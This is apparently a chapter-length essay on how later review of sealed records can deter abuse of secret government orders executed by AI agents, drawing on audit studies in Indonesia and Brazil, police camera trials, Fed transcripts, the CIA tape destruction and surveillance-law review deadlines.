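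## Whether the prospect of later review deters abuse

A reviewer opens the record of the payments order on 7 April, weeks after the block ended. Her review can still protect the next firm if officials don't send abusive orders because they expect to suffer for them. The share of abusive orders deterred this way, *d* in the earlier arithmetic, depends on what an official stands to gain and lose. Audits, police cameras and published transcripts provide some evidence of how people behave when they know someone may check on them later.

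### What an abusive order costs the official

An official who weighs only personal gains and losses will drop an abusive order if

*G* < *f* × *e* × *u* × *S* × *v*^*t*

- *G* is the gain, for example a promotion from a minister whose rival loses a donor.
- *f* is the chance that a reviewer opens the record.
- *e* is the chance that she recognises the abuse.
- *u* is the chance that recognised abuse leads to a sanction.
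- *S* is the size of the sanction, on the same scale as the gain.
- *v* is a yearly discount factor and *t* the number of years until the sanction. If *v* is 0.8, a penalty due in a year weighs 80% as much as one today.

With the invented values *f* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5, *u* = 0.3 and *S* = 100, the expected cost before discounting is 3.

| Share of records opened | Sanction after one year | Sanction after five years |
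|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 12 | 4.9 |

An official who gains 5 from the order, a twentieth of the sanction, would drop the order in only one of these four cases, the one where reviewers open every record and the sanction comes after one year.

Because the terms are multiplied, the expected penalty is zero if any term is zero. Opening every record does not deter abuse if nobody punishes what reviewers find. Doubling the sanction would double the expected penalty if the other terms stayed the same, but it might make colleagues and juries more reluctant to impose it, which would lower *u*.

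The same calculation applies to honest officials. If a reviewer mistakes 5% of honest orders for abuse and every record is opened, the expected penalty for an honest order is 1 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 × 0.8, or 1.2. That is a tenth of the expected penalty for an abusive order, but it may still deter an honest official, who may gain almost nothing personally from stopping an arms shipment. A reviewer's ability to tell honest orders from abusive ones therefore matters more than severity.

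Deterrence depends on the official's own estimates of these values, so an official who expects to control the reviewing body will set *f* at zero. Some officials don't calculate at all, and some wouldn't abuse their power whatever the odds. AI agents may also increase *G*, since an official who needs no accomplices doesn't have to share the gain or worry that one of them will testify.

### Road audits in Indonesia

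The best experimental evidence comes from 608 Indonesian villages that had received government money, typically about $8,800, and were about to surface a dirt road. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly chose some subdistricts whose villages were told, before construction began, that state auditors were certain to inspect their project. The other villages kept the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

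To measure theft independently, engineers dug sample holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with the cost the village had reported. Some material is always lost even without theft, so the team also built four short test roads to measure this loss.

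In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The reduction was about eight percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but in one it was under five and not statistically significant. Villages audited only after construction did about as well as those also audited during it, so the threat seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. This supports deferred review, with the caveat that auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict early to show that the threat was real.

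Theft fell by less than a third, a disappointing result given that the chance of an audit rose about 25-fold. Olken attributes this to auditors rarely finding proof. They reported some problem in 90% of villages, but mostly bad paperwork, such as an expenditure ledger that broke the rules or a purchase without proper tenders. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. They mainly had to fear the auditors reading out their findings at a public meeting, and the voters who heard them. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that an expected audit cut missing spending to about 6%. In terms of the model, *f* was 1, while *e* and *u* stayed low except where voters could punish officials.

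Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had no clear effect on total theft. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. A scheme for secret orders could use the same motive by telling the shipping firm about the block once it is safe to do so, since nobody has a stronger interest in finding any error.

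### Lottery audits in Brazil

Brazil provides a longer test with heavier penalties. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to check how they had spent federal money. It had audited 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer corrupt irregularities, but no less mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

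Audits also raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by half a percentage point, or about 20%, mostly in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district. Convicted mayors could not run for any office for at least five years. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, though that share depends on their model.

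The model treats corruption as a matter of degree. Let *x* be the effort a mayor puts into stealing, and let the chance of legal action be *λx*, where *λ* rises with the chance of an audit that the mayor expects. The penalty is *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*, so bigger thefts are both riskier and more heavily punished. A mayor in a second and final term, who has no election to lose, maximizes *x* − *λx*(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*). The best choice for the mayor is

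*x* = (1 − *b*₀*λ*) / (2*b*₁*λ*)

If *b*₀ and *b*₁ are both 1, raising *λ* from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces *x* from 2 to 0.75, so the mayor steals much less but doesn't stop. Similarly, an official who would have used a secret order to block the donor's payments for ten days might block them for three, or pick a less prominent donor.

In simulations with the estimated model, making legal consequences 10% more severe reduced corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduced it by 9.3% among second-term mayors and 14.6% among those who could run again. This suggests that proportional increases in audit frequency and in the severity of consequences have roughly the same effect, as expected if deterrence depends on the two multiplied together.

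Mayors could not know how many audit lotteries the government would hold, so they had to learn the risk from experience. Suppose a mayor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one audit in five terms, or a 20% risk. After an audit, the estimate rises to two in six, or 33%. After a term without one, it falls to one in six, or 17%. Mayors also learn from news of audits elsewhere. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station, but made no difference in towns without local media. A blog cited by Avis and colleagues describes a mayor who left in a small plane after the radio reported a neighbouring mayor's arrest.

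Officials in a security ministry would not hear such a broadcast. If reviewers punish someone in secret, colleagues may conclude that reviews have no consequences. The reviewing body should therefore tell everyone authorized to issue secret orders what it found and what happened to the official, leaving out the target and the sources.

Other studies that Avis and colleagues summarize had similar results. In 2009 Brazil's auditors told 120 municipalities that they would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that this reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, where politicians could anticipate when audits would happen, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

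### Cameras in Washington

A record alone may do very little to deter abuse. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, describes a trial in Washington, DC, which introduced the cameras in 2015 and 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers evidently followed the assignment.

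The cameras had no detectable effect on conduct. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, and 57 more complaints, with a standard error of 41. The 95% range for force runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more, so a modest benefit is possible, but Yokum and colleagues consider the trial large enough to have detected even small effects. In 2020, Cynthia Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and also found no consistent effect on force, although complaints against officers fell somewhat.

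Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations for finding no effect from the cameras. Officers may have forgotten they were wearing them. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, though the result was the same at night, when fewer people film. About a third of calls involved both officers with cameras and officers without them, so the cameras may have influenced the officers without them too, but neither group's conduct changed when the cameras arrived.

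The Washington trial randomly assigned cameras, but it did not change the consequences for officers who used too much force or assign supervisors to watch the videos. Footage that no supervisor is assigned to watch resembles a sealed record that nobody is due to open, so the result suggests that requiring officials to make such records would not change much by itself.

### Transcripts that open after five years

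Behaviour seems to have changed at the US Federal Reserve, even though the delay before publication was long and there was no formal penalty. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed published the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new meetings, with a five-year delay. It releases a full calendar year at a time, so parts of the record stay closed for six years, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

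Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that publishing transcripts would make the Fed's meetings "nearly unproductive" (LSE, *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, 2017). He expected candid argument and tentative new ideas to disappear.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to compare what the same 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. In the debate on interest rates, each member asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers. These averages don't by themselves show that the discovery caused the changes, because the economy was also changing and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly.

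To isolate the effect of reputation, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who had more to prove, with experienced ones. The newer members cited more data and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, which they could prepare for. They interjected less and used less dissenting language in the debate on rates, which was less scripted. They also had more influence on what their colleagues talked about. Hansen and colleagues took this as a sign that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity.

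For sealed records, this means that someone who will read the record in five years can still influence what people do today. It also suggests that officials would probably cite more figures and admit fewer doubts in their rationales, which would do the most damage to the field for evidence against the order. Reviewers can counter this by giving officials credit for frank doubts, even those that turned out to be correct.

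None of these settings closely resembles a security ministry.

| Setting | Why review could influence people there | What differs for a secret order |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian roads | Anyone could dig up the road, and the village heard the findings | There may be no physical evidence, and the public hears nothing for years |
| Brazilian towns | Police, prosecutors and voters received the reports | Few people may read the findings, and the prosecutors may answer to the same government |
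| Washington cameras | The recording showed the event, and civilians could complain | The official writes the record, and the target may not know that an order exists |
| Federal Reserve | Publication was nearly certain, and members cared about their standing as experts | Reviewers may open only a sample, and only they may ever judge the official |

Most of the differences make deterrence weaker for secret orders, but the smaller number of officials makes it stronger. A ministry has far fewer officials who can give secret orders than Brazil has mayors, so a reviewing body could open every record and question every official in person.

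### The CIA's interrogation tapes

The CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes shows how an official can avoid almost every deterrent in the model. In 2002, CIA officers videotaped the interrogation, including waterboarding, of two prisoners at a secret site in Thailand. The agency's inspector general reviewed the 92 tapes in 2003 and found 11 of them blank. In November 2005, a week after the *Washington Post* reported on the secret prisons, Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, ordered staff to destroy all the tapes.

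White House and senior CIA lawyers had advised against destroying the tapes. Rodriguez has said two lawyers in his own service told him it was legal and within his authority. According to an internal email that the CIA later released, he thought the trouble from destroying them would be nothing compared with what would follow if the public saw them.

A guilty official deciding whether to destroy a record compares two expected penalties. In an invented example, leaving the record where reviewers will certainly open it carries an expected penalty of 12. If he destroys it, there is a 0.5 chance that anyone finds out, and then a 0.1 chance of a sanction of 100 five years later. Discounted for the delay, that expected penalty is only about 1.6. A law that allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct an investigation changes little if prosecutors rarely use it.

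The public learned about the tapes in December 2007. A special prosecutor investigated for almost three years, and in November 2010, as the five-year limitation period ran out, the Justice Department announced that it would charge nobody for destroying them. The CIA gave Rodriguez a letter of reprimand in 2011, after he had retired. A judge made the agency use public money to pay legal fees to the ACLU, which had sued for records of the interrogations.

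The destruction led Senate staff to start reading the agency's written cables about the interrogations, and this grew into the committee's review of the interrogation programme, which Rodriguez presumably didn't want. If copies had been held in escrow, he would have had nothing to gain from destroying his own, and the committee would not have had to rely on cables written by the people it was investigating.

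### What else shrinks the sanction

Most US federal crimes have a limitation period of five years, which normally runs from the crime and not from its discovery. If a record stays sealed for four years, prosecutors have one year left to investigate, and if it stays sealed for six, they usually can no longer bring charges. Congress could pause the period until a reviewer opens the record. It would have to do so before the period expires, because the Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature cannot revive a prosecution after that point.

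Legal advice protects officials more directly. In 2009 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on its own memos. Its ethics office found that two of the lawyers who wrote the memos had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled the finding in 2010 and called their conduct poor judgment. Hardly anyone was punished, because the interrogators could cite the lawyers' advice and the lawyers had not interrogated anyone themselves.

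A defence based on legal advice generally requires the client to have told the lawyer all the important facts. A sealed rationale could make that easier to check, since it would show what an official told the lawyer at the time. If the official concealed a firm owner's donations from the lawyer, for example, the advice should offer no protection.

Leaving office removes some sanctions, since a ministry cannot dismiss someone who has retired and voters cannot reject someone who isn't running. Avis and colleagues cite earlier research that found much more corruption among Brazilian mayors in their final term than among those who could run again. An official who plans to leave in six months has little to fear from a review a year from now unless it can lead to prosecution or loss of pension.

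Presidents have the strongest protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Courts may not examine the president's motives when they separate official from unofficial acts, and prosecutors generally may not use immune acts as evidence of other crimes. A president's sealed rationale might therefore clearly show that he ordered the block to hurt an opponent, yet never reach a jury. Congress could use it in an impeachment, but conviction would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

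The ruling does not extend immunity to officials who carry out a president's orders, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes, even before anyone charges them. On 24 December 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president during the Iran-Contra affair, pardoned six people involved in it, including a former defence secretary whose trial was about to start. In 1990, a jury convicted Poindexter, who had torn up the finding, but an appeals court reversed the verdict because his testimony to Congress, given under a promise of immunity, might have influenced witnesses. A reviewing body that questions an official before prosecutors do could undermine a prosecution in the same way.

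If an official thinks there is an 80% chance of a pardon, the expected penalty falls from 12 to 2.4, the same as if reviewers opened only one record in five. A pardon is also available when an official most needs it, after the worst abuses, because the president who wanted the order can grant it.

Smaller sanctions that need no prosecutor are harder to escape. The reviewing body could suspend an official's authority to issue secret orders, and the gateway would then automatically reject any secret orders from that official. Suppose a suspension has a severity of 20, follows recognised abuse 90% of the time and comes three months after the order. If reviewers open every record and recognise half of the abuse, the expected penalty, discounted for the delay, is about 8.5. A sanction five times as severe that is unlikely and comes after five years has an expected penalty of only 4.9. A suspension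 would deter an ambitious official in mid-career more than one who wanted to issue a single order before retiring.

### Gross's argument for disclosure and later approval

An official may also break the law in good faith. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross considers an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe. He argues that she may have to break the law, but that she should admit the act was illegal, publicly disclose what she did and why, and let the public decide how to respond.

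The public can respond through its institutions. Prosecutors may charge the official, a jury may convict or acquit her, and a legislature may pass a law that protects her from lawsuits. Voters may remove her or the politicians who defend her. Gross wants to keep the ordinary law intact. If courts stretch the law to permit an emergency measure, officials can use the precedent long after the emergency has ended. A pardon for one person leaves the prohibition in place.

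In 1861, Abraham Lincoln expanded the army without waiting for Congress. He told Congress in July that he had trusted it to ratify the measures "whether strictly legal or not", and it approved them in August.

Gross thinks that officials are restrained by not knowing whether the public will approve their acts afterwards, because someone who may go to prison will break the law only if the need seems overwhelming. This works only if approval depends on whether the need was real. Suppose the sanction for an unapproved act is 100, and the public would approve 90% of necessary acts but only 30% of unnecessary ones. The expected sanction is then 10 for a necessary act and 70 for an unnecessary one.

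The main objection is that frightened people approve too much. If fear raises the approval rates to 95% and 80%, the expected penalties fall to 5 and 20, and many officials would accept 20 to look decisive. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress made it a crime to disobey the resulting orders about a month later, with hardly any opposition, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000. Roosevelt claimed legal authority, so this is not exactly the case Gross describes, but it shows how little a fearful legislature may restrain officials, especially when the people harmed are an unpopular minority.

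A later reviewer may be calmer than the official who gave the order, but she also knows whether the feared attack came. That knowledge creates a different bias, since an order based on strong evidence can look foolish if nothing happened. The sealed rationale helps because it records what the official knew at the time.

Gross's proposal depends on open disclosure, so in that respect it fits secret orders badly. The ministry can't announce that it has blocked the shipping firm without exposing the informant. A committee with security clearance could give provisional approval and the public could judge years later, but the committee would lack the public's authority, and the public's judgment would come too late to restrain anyone.

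An official following Gross would have to state in the sealed record's field for legal authority that she has none. An AI agent cannot read that record, so it would carry out an order that its author considered illegal. The official should therefore have to declare the lack of authority in the visible terms of the order. An agent that follows the law would then refuse, and she would need to persuade people to act instead. Gross's official is supposed to carry the risk personally, so it seems right that she should also have to ask others to share it.

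### When the record makes abuse worse

People can come to treat a sealed record as permission to carry out an order. If an official tells doubtful colleagues that everything is on file for the reviewers, they may stop asking questions. The AI agent is similarly designed to obey once it has a valid receipt.

Whether sealed records and later review reduce abuse depends on what they replace. Suppose officials want to issue 50 abusive orders a year, and a ministry that requires prior approval stops half of them. If it switches to sealed records and the prospect of review deters only 15, then 35 go ahead instead of 25. In a ministry that previously had no checks, the number would fall from 50 to 35. A government could therefore present the scheme as a new safeguard even when it replaces a more effective one.

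Officials may also switch to abuses that reviewers don't check. In the Indonesian villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to get a paid job on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. The auditors did not check who was hired. Olken thinks the jobs were probably a substitute for stealing money, though relatives may have been more reliable workers. Similarly, an official who no longer dares to block a donor's payments might send tax inspectors to the donor's offices every week. Reviewers would have to examine the order and also check which other agencies were looking into the donor at the time.

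Sealed records give ordinary officials a reason not to abuse power. Their most dangerous effect is that they also give a leader who has already abused power, and who can stop the review, a reason to stay in office. While in office, he can dismiss reviewers, replace custodians and promise pardons, but once he leaves, a successor may open everything. If he has issued 20 abusive orders and each adds an expected penalty of 12 after his departure, he faces a total expected penalty of 240 for leaving, on a scale where a ruined career counts as 100. He might then do more to win the next election or to cancel it.

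A promise of immunity would make it easier for a ruler to leave office, but would also remove the threat of punishment. Chile's military ruler Augusto Pinochet stepped down as president in 1990 after losing a referendum. An amnesty that his government had decreed in 1978 protected him, and he remained head of the army for eight years before becoming a senator with immunity. The transition was peaceful, but for years the courts could do little for the victims.

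Designers can reduce the conflict by having reviewers examine each order within weeks. A leader would then face consequences after the first few abuses, when the penalty is still small enough to accept. Custodians he cannot dismiss would also give him less reason to stay in power, since the records would open anyway.

A lower penalty for early confession could also help. Suppose an official who asks the reviewers to open her own record, and compensates the firm, receives a guaranteed penalty of 8. If the expected penalty for waiting is 12, she is better off confessing. If the review is five years away and the expected penalty for waiting is only 4.9, she will keep quiet. The offer also works only while the reviewers are in place, so a leader who expects to replace them next month has no reason to accept it.

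## How long review can safely be delayed

The official gave the payments order on 3 March, and the block runs out on 13 March. Under the order's receipt, a reviewer can open the record on 7 April. That date suits a reviewer who wants to test the rationale, because the ship docks on 2 April and inspectors will have looked for the rifles by the 7th. But a review in April is too late to help an innocent firm that has already run out of money, so the record also needs a review while the block is still in force.

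### Review delay and disclosure delay

Review delay is the time from an order to its examination by a reviewer cleared to see secrets. Disclosure delay is the time from the order to the publication of all or part of its record. Officials can justify both by the need to protect their sources, but this is a much better reason to delay publication than review. If a newspaper prints an informant's report on an arms dealer, the dealer can read it, and the informant may be in danger for decades. A cleared reviewer can read the same report in a guarded room without the dealer learning anything.

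Under British surveillance law, review happens much sooner than public disclosure. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, has to approve a warrant to intercept someone's calls before it takes effect or, in urgent cases, within three working days. The public sees only yearly totals. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that oversees these powers, covers warrants from January 2024 onwards. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner sent it to the prime minister in July 2025, and it was published that December. An urgent warrant from early January 2024 was therefore reviewed within days but did not appear in the published totals for almost two years. Some of the disclosure delay is ordinary slowness, and IPCO (2025) apologised for publishing the previous year's report late.

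Sometimes a government makes even a cleared reviewer wait. In 2023 the British foreign secretary refused to let the commissioner see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, according to IPCO. The commissioner challenged the decision, and the government released the documents in September 2024, at least eight months later. The delay seems to have protected no secret, since the commissioner is a judge whose office routinely reads MI5's warrants.

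### The leak risk from another reader

Every person who reads a secret might leak it, so officials may want to postpone review until the secret matters less. How much this helps depends on how many people already know. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 people in the ministry know about an informant who will be in danger for two years, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking. The chance of a leak from the ministry is about 4.7%. Two reviewers who read the file on the first day raise it to 5.5%, and two who read it after a year raise it to 5.1%. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, but nobody can correct a bad order during that year.

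The case for early review is weaker if only two people know the secret, since adding two reviewers would double the risk. A reviewing body that reads every record is also worth more to a foreign spy than a clerk who reads one. But both problems are reasons to limit who reads a record rather than to delay review for everyone. US covert-action law lets the president inform eight congressional leaders instead of two full committees. A ministry could likewise name two reviewers for its most sensitive orders.

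The risk of a leak justifies a short delay in review when an operation is about to end. If police plan to raid a warehouse tomorrow, a reviewer can read the rationale the day after, provided nothing irreversible happens before then.

### Deadlines in existing law

Several laws already let officials act first and set a deadline for the next step. The first two rules in the table come from the U.S. Code sections *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* and *Issuance of order*, both on govinfo. The British rule is in *Lawful interception of communications*, and FindLaw reproduces the rule on searches. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* describes the limits on military action. The last rule comes from Executive Order 13526.

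| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency wiretap | The interception begins | Application to a judge within 48 hours | Interception ends. The law treats the contents as unlawfully obtained, and the target gets notice within 90 days unless a judge postpones it |
| US emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance | The attorney general authorises it and tells a judge | Application within 7 days | Surveillance ends on denial or after 7 days. Agencies may not use the results in any trial or hearing |
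| UK urgent interception warrant | A minister issues the warrant | A judicial commissioner decides by the end of the third working day | The warrant ends and nobody can renew it |
| US delayed-notice search | Agents carry out a search that a judge has already approved | Notice to the target within 30 days, or by a later date that the judge sets | Agents must notify the target, unless the judge extends the delay, usually by up to 90 days at a time |
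| War Powers Resolution | The president reports to Congress, which is due within 48 hours of the start of hostilities | 60 days, plus up to 30 for a safe withdrawal | The president must end the hostilities, but nothing stops them automatically |
| Automatic declassification of US records with historical value | An agency creates the record | The end of the year 25 years later | The record opens unless the agency obtains an exemption, which for human sources can last 75 years or more |

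The delayed-notice and declassification rules limit how long disclosure can be delayed. Delaying notice of a search doesn't postpone review, because a judge has already reviewed the search. The three surveillance rules limit how long review itself can be delayed and, like the 48-hour rule for covert-action findings, allow days rather than years.

These three rules differ most in what an official loses when a reviewer refuses approval. If a judge rejects a US emergency wiretap, prosecutors lose the recordings and the target finds out. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a commissioner can order the destruction of what a refused warrant produced, but anything agents did before the refusal stays lawful. An official who wanted to block a donor's payments for three days before an election would lose nothing under the British rule. A payment block also produces no recordings for a court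 to exclude. When a reviewer refuses to approve a secret order, the state should therefore have to compensate the target and disclose the block to them once that is safe.

Under the American rule on emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance, the attorney general both authorises the surveillance and assesses whether agencies obey the ban on using the results. This weakens enforcement, so a reviewer of secret orders should make that check herself. But the rule usefully requires the attorney general to tell a judge at the moment of authorisation, then allows a week to finish the application. For emergency wiretaps, the D.C. Council code sets one limit of 12 hours and another of 72 hours for completing the application. Early notice prevents officials from waiting to see how an operation turns out before deciding whether to report it. For secret orders, the escrow could automatically send the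 reviewer a copy of each receipt.

Review deadlines for an AI agent should be set in hours rather than working days, because the agent keeps working through weekends and holidays. A deadline of three working days lasts five days if it starts on a Friday and a full week if it starts on the Thursday before Easter.

### The Iran deadline of May 2026

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a weaker kind of deadline because the president can dispute when it applies. US forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and President Trump reported this to Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May. On 30 April, Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire pauses or stops the clock. The next day, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April. According to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have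 "terminated"* (2026), the United States was still blockading Iranian ports and had more than 50,000 service members in the region.

Members of Congress also disagreed about the date. Rimmer (2026), in *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval*, reports that some Republicans accepted Hegseth's argument and others thought the president could add 30 days. Some Democrats thought Iran had posed no imminent threat, so the president had never been entitled to the first 60. The Senate had just rejected, for the sixth time, a measure requiring congressional approval for further action.

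The War Powers Resolution originally let Congress end a military operation by a vote that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, as NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) explains. Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, so if Congress does nothing, the operation continues.

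Deeks includes the 48-hour and six-month reports under this law among possible models for reporting on national security AI. Such reports would keep Congress informed, but the Iran case suggests they would not stop much. Designers have a better option with an AI system, because the gateway can end an order if the reviewer does nothing. The gateway's clock should start when the agent acts, which software can record, and no official should be able to pause it by arguing about what counts as a block.

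### The latest safe review date

A review can save the target only if the reviewer finishes before the harm becomes irreversible. If the harm becomes irreversible after time *T* and the reviewer needs time *R*, the review must begin by *T* − *R*.

Suppose the shipping firm has less cash than in the earlier example and fails after 10 days without payments. If review takes 3 days, it must begin by day 7, which is 10 March. A reviewer who begins on day 8 finishes on day 11, after the firm has failed. The ten-day block would also have lapsed by then, but too late to save the firm.

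| Order | Harm becomes irreversible after | Review takes | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the firm's payments | 10 days | 3 days | Day 7 |
| The same block, with an election on day 5 | 5 days | 3 days | Day 2 |
| Hold a container of fruit | 36 hours | 12 hours | Hour 24 |
| Disconnect a server that a hospital relies on | 4 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours before the order |

The longest safe delay for the server is negative, so later review cannot work and the official needs prior approval, as with an order that is irreversible from the start.

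Neither *T* nor *R* is known exactly, so both need cautious estimates. If the firm might fail at any time between day 8 and day 18, the reviewer should use day 8 and begin by day 5. *R* must include the time a record spends in the queue and the time banks take to release the money. If 20 records are waiting and the reviewers complete 10 a day, the payments record has to join the queue two days earlier, by day 3.

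The formula gives the latest acceptable time for a review, and an earlier one is nearly always better for the firm, which loses money every day. But evidence can take time to appear. On 10 March the reviewer can already check the sources cited in the rationale and use the payment system to find out whether the firm tried to send the last instalment, but she can't yet know whether the ship carries rifles. She should make a provisional decision then to protect the firm, and return to the record on 7 April, when she may still be able to expose a false rationale that looked convincing in March.

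### Forty orders a day

A fixed deadline works less well when an AI agent carries out many orders. If officials send *r* orders a day and reviewers check each one *t* days later, about *r* × *t* orders are waiting for review at any time. At 40 orders a day, a two-day delay leaves 80 unreviewed and a seven-day delay leaves 280. If one order in twenty is abusive, those backlogs contain about 4 and 14 abusive orders.

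The harm grows faster than the number of orders, because earlier orders keep causing harm while new ones arrive. Suppose there are 40 new blocks each day, and each costs its target 10,000 a day. The first day's blocks cost 400,000 that day and every day after. The total is 1.2 million after two days and 11.2 million after seven, so a delay three and a half times as long causes more than nine times as much harm.

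Britain's well-established review body handled an average of two to three urgent warrants a day in 2024. According to IPCO, 264 of 3,058 interception warrants and 565 of 3,028 warrants for hacking into devices were urgent, a total of 829. A commissioner had to decide each one within three working days. An agent that receives 40 orders a day would produce 14,600 cases a year, almost 18 times as many. This comparison understates the commissioners' capacity, since they also examined in advance more than 5,000 ordinary warrants of these two kinds. Even so, a body reviewing AI orders would need a much larger staff to meet the British deadline.

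A cap on unreviewed orders automatically shortens the possible delay when orders come faster. Suppose the gateway blocks any new secret order while 80 are waiting for review. At 40 orders a day, this works like a two-day deadline. If officials suddenly send 400 a day, the agent stops after about five hours, whereas a two-day deadline would let 800 orders through before any review was due.

The cap also limits the backlog when reviewers are slow. If they complete 30 records a day while officials send 40, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches the cap on the eighth day. From then on, officials can send only 30 a day, and a ministry that wants more secret orders has to press for more reviewers. If there were only a deadline, the reviewers would have to miss deadlines or skim the files.

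Officials could abuse a cap by filling it with trivial orders to delay a colleague's inconvenient order. Each official should therefore have a separate share of the cap, with some places kept free for emergencies. An urgent order beyond the cap could still go ahead with a duty judge's prior approval. For thousands of minor orders, where reviewers read only a sample, the gateway could release orders in batches, starting each batch only after reviewers have finished the sample from the previous one.

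Counting orders also doesn't distinguish a small block from a ruinous one. A trigger based on harm would start a review once the estimated losses from all unreviewed orders reached, say, 500,000. In the example above, 40 blocks a day would reach this on the second day, and a single block that costs its target 250,000 a day would reach it after two days. The payment system, not the issuing official, should supply the amounts, though it cannot measure a lost contract or a damaged election campaign. The safest rule starts the review at the latest safe date, the cap or the harm trigger, whichever comes first.

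### The case for publishing later

The political theorist Dennis Thompson writes in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that citizens need to know what officials do in order to hold them to account, but that some policies citizens would support fail if everyone knows about them. He discusses two ways to ease this conflict. Officials can keep a policy secret for a limited time and disclose it later, or the public can debate a type of policy in advance without learning about individual cases, as when citizens approve of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are. In his view, secrecy about a policy is acceptable only if the decision to keep it secret is open to public debate.

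Under Thompson's test, parliament should openly debate whether a ministry may secretly block payments for ten days, who reviews the blocks, and when the records become public. The shipping firm's name can stay secret. A classified directive that created the whole scheme would fail the test even if the orders under it were reasonable.

Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, makes a more practical case for later review in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). Leaders need secrecy to deal with enemies, but they can also use it to hide incompetence or corruption. Citizens who cannot tell which is happening may refuse to support a policy that deserves support. Colaresi proposes retrospective oversight, in which leaders keep their secrets for now but expect legislators, journalists and people who request documents to uncover them later. That expectation gives citizens some reason to believe claims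 they cannot yet check.

He compares democracies by their freedom-of-information laws on national security, their legislatures' powers to investigate and their protection of the press. Countries with stronger oversight tended to do better in international disputes, which counts against the common belief that oversight weakens a state abroad. But wealth and stability may explain both the oversight and the diplomatic success. The comparison also measures success in disputes rather than prevention of abuse, and it does little to show whether records should open after five years or twenty-five.

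Late publication has limits as a punishment. The standard US declassification date comes after 25 years, so an official who signs an order at 50 is 75 by then, and voters can't remove a government that left office decades ago. The government also influences what stays secret after that date. Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts did influence its members, but the delay was short enough for publication to affect their careers and reputations.

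Publication is probably more useful as a check on the reviewers. If a reviewing body approves every block for ten years, nobody outside can tell at the time whether the ministry was careful or the reviewers were lazy. Once the records open, journalists and historians can compare the rationales with what happened. It would be reasonable to publish the rules at once, the number of orders and findings each year, and redacted records after five to ten years. Informants' names could stay secret for their lifetimes.

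### How delays grow

The short delay allowed by a new scheme may grow over time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, at *92 STAT. 1792*, gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply to a judge after starting emergency surveillance. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The extra time presumably helps lawyers write better applications, but the surveillance can now run seven times as long before a judge sees one.

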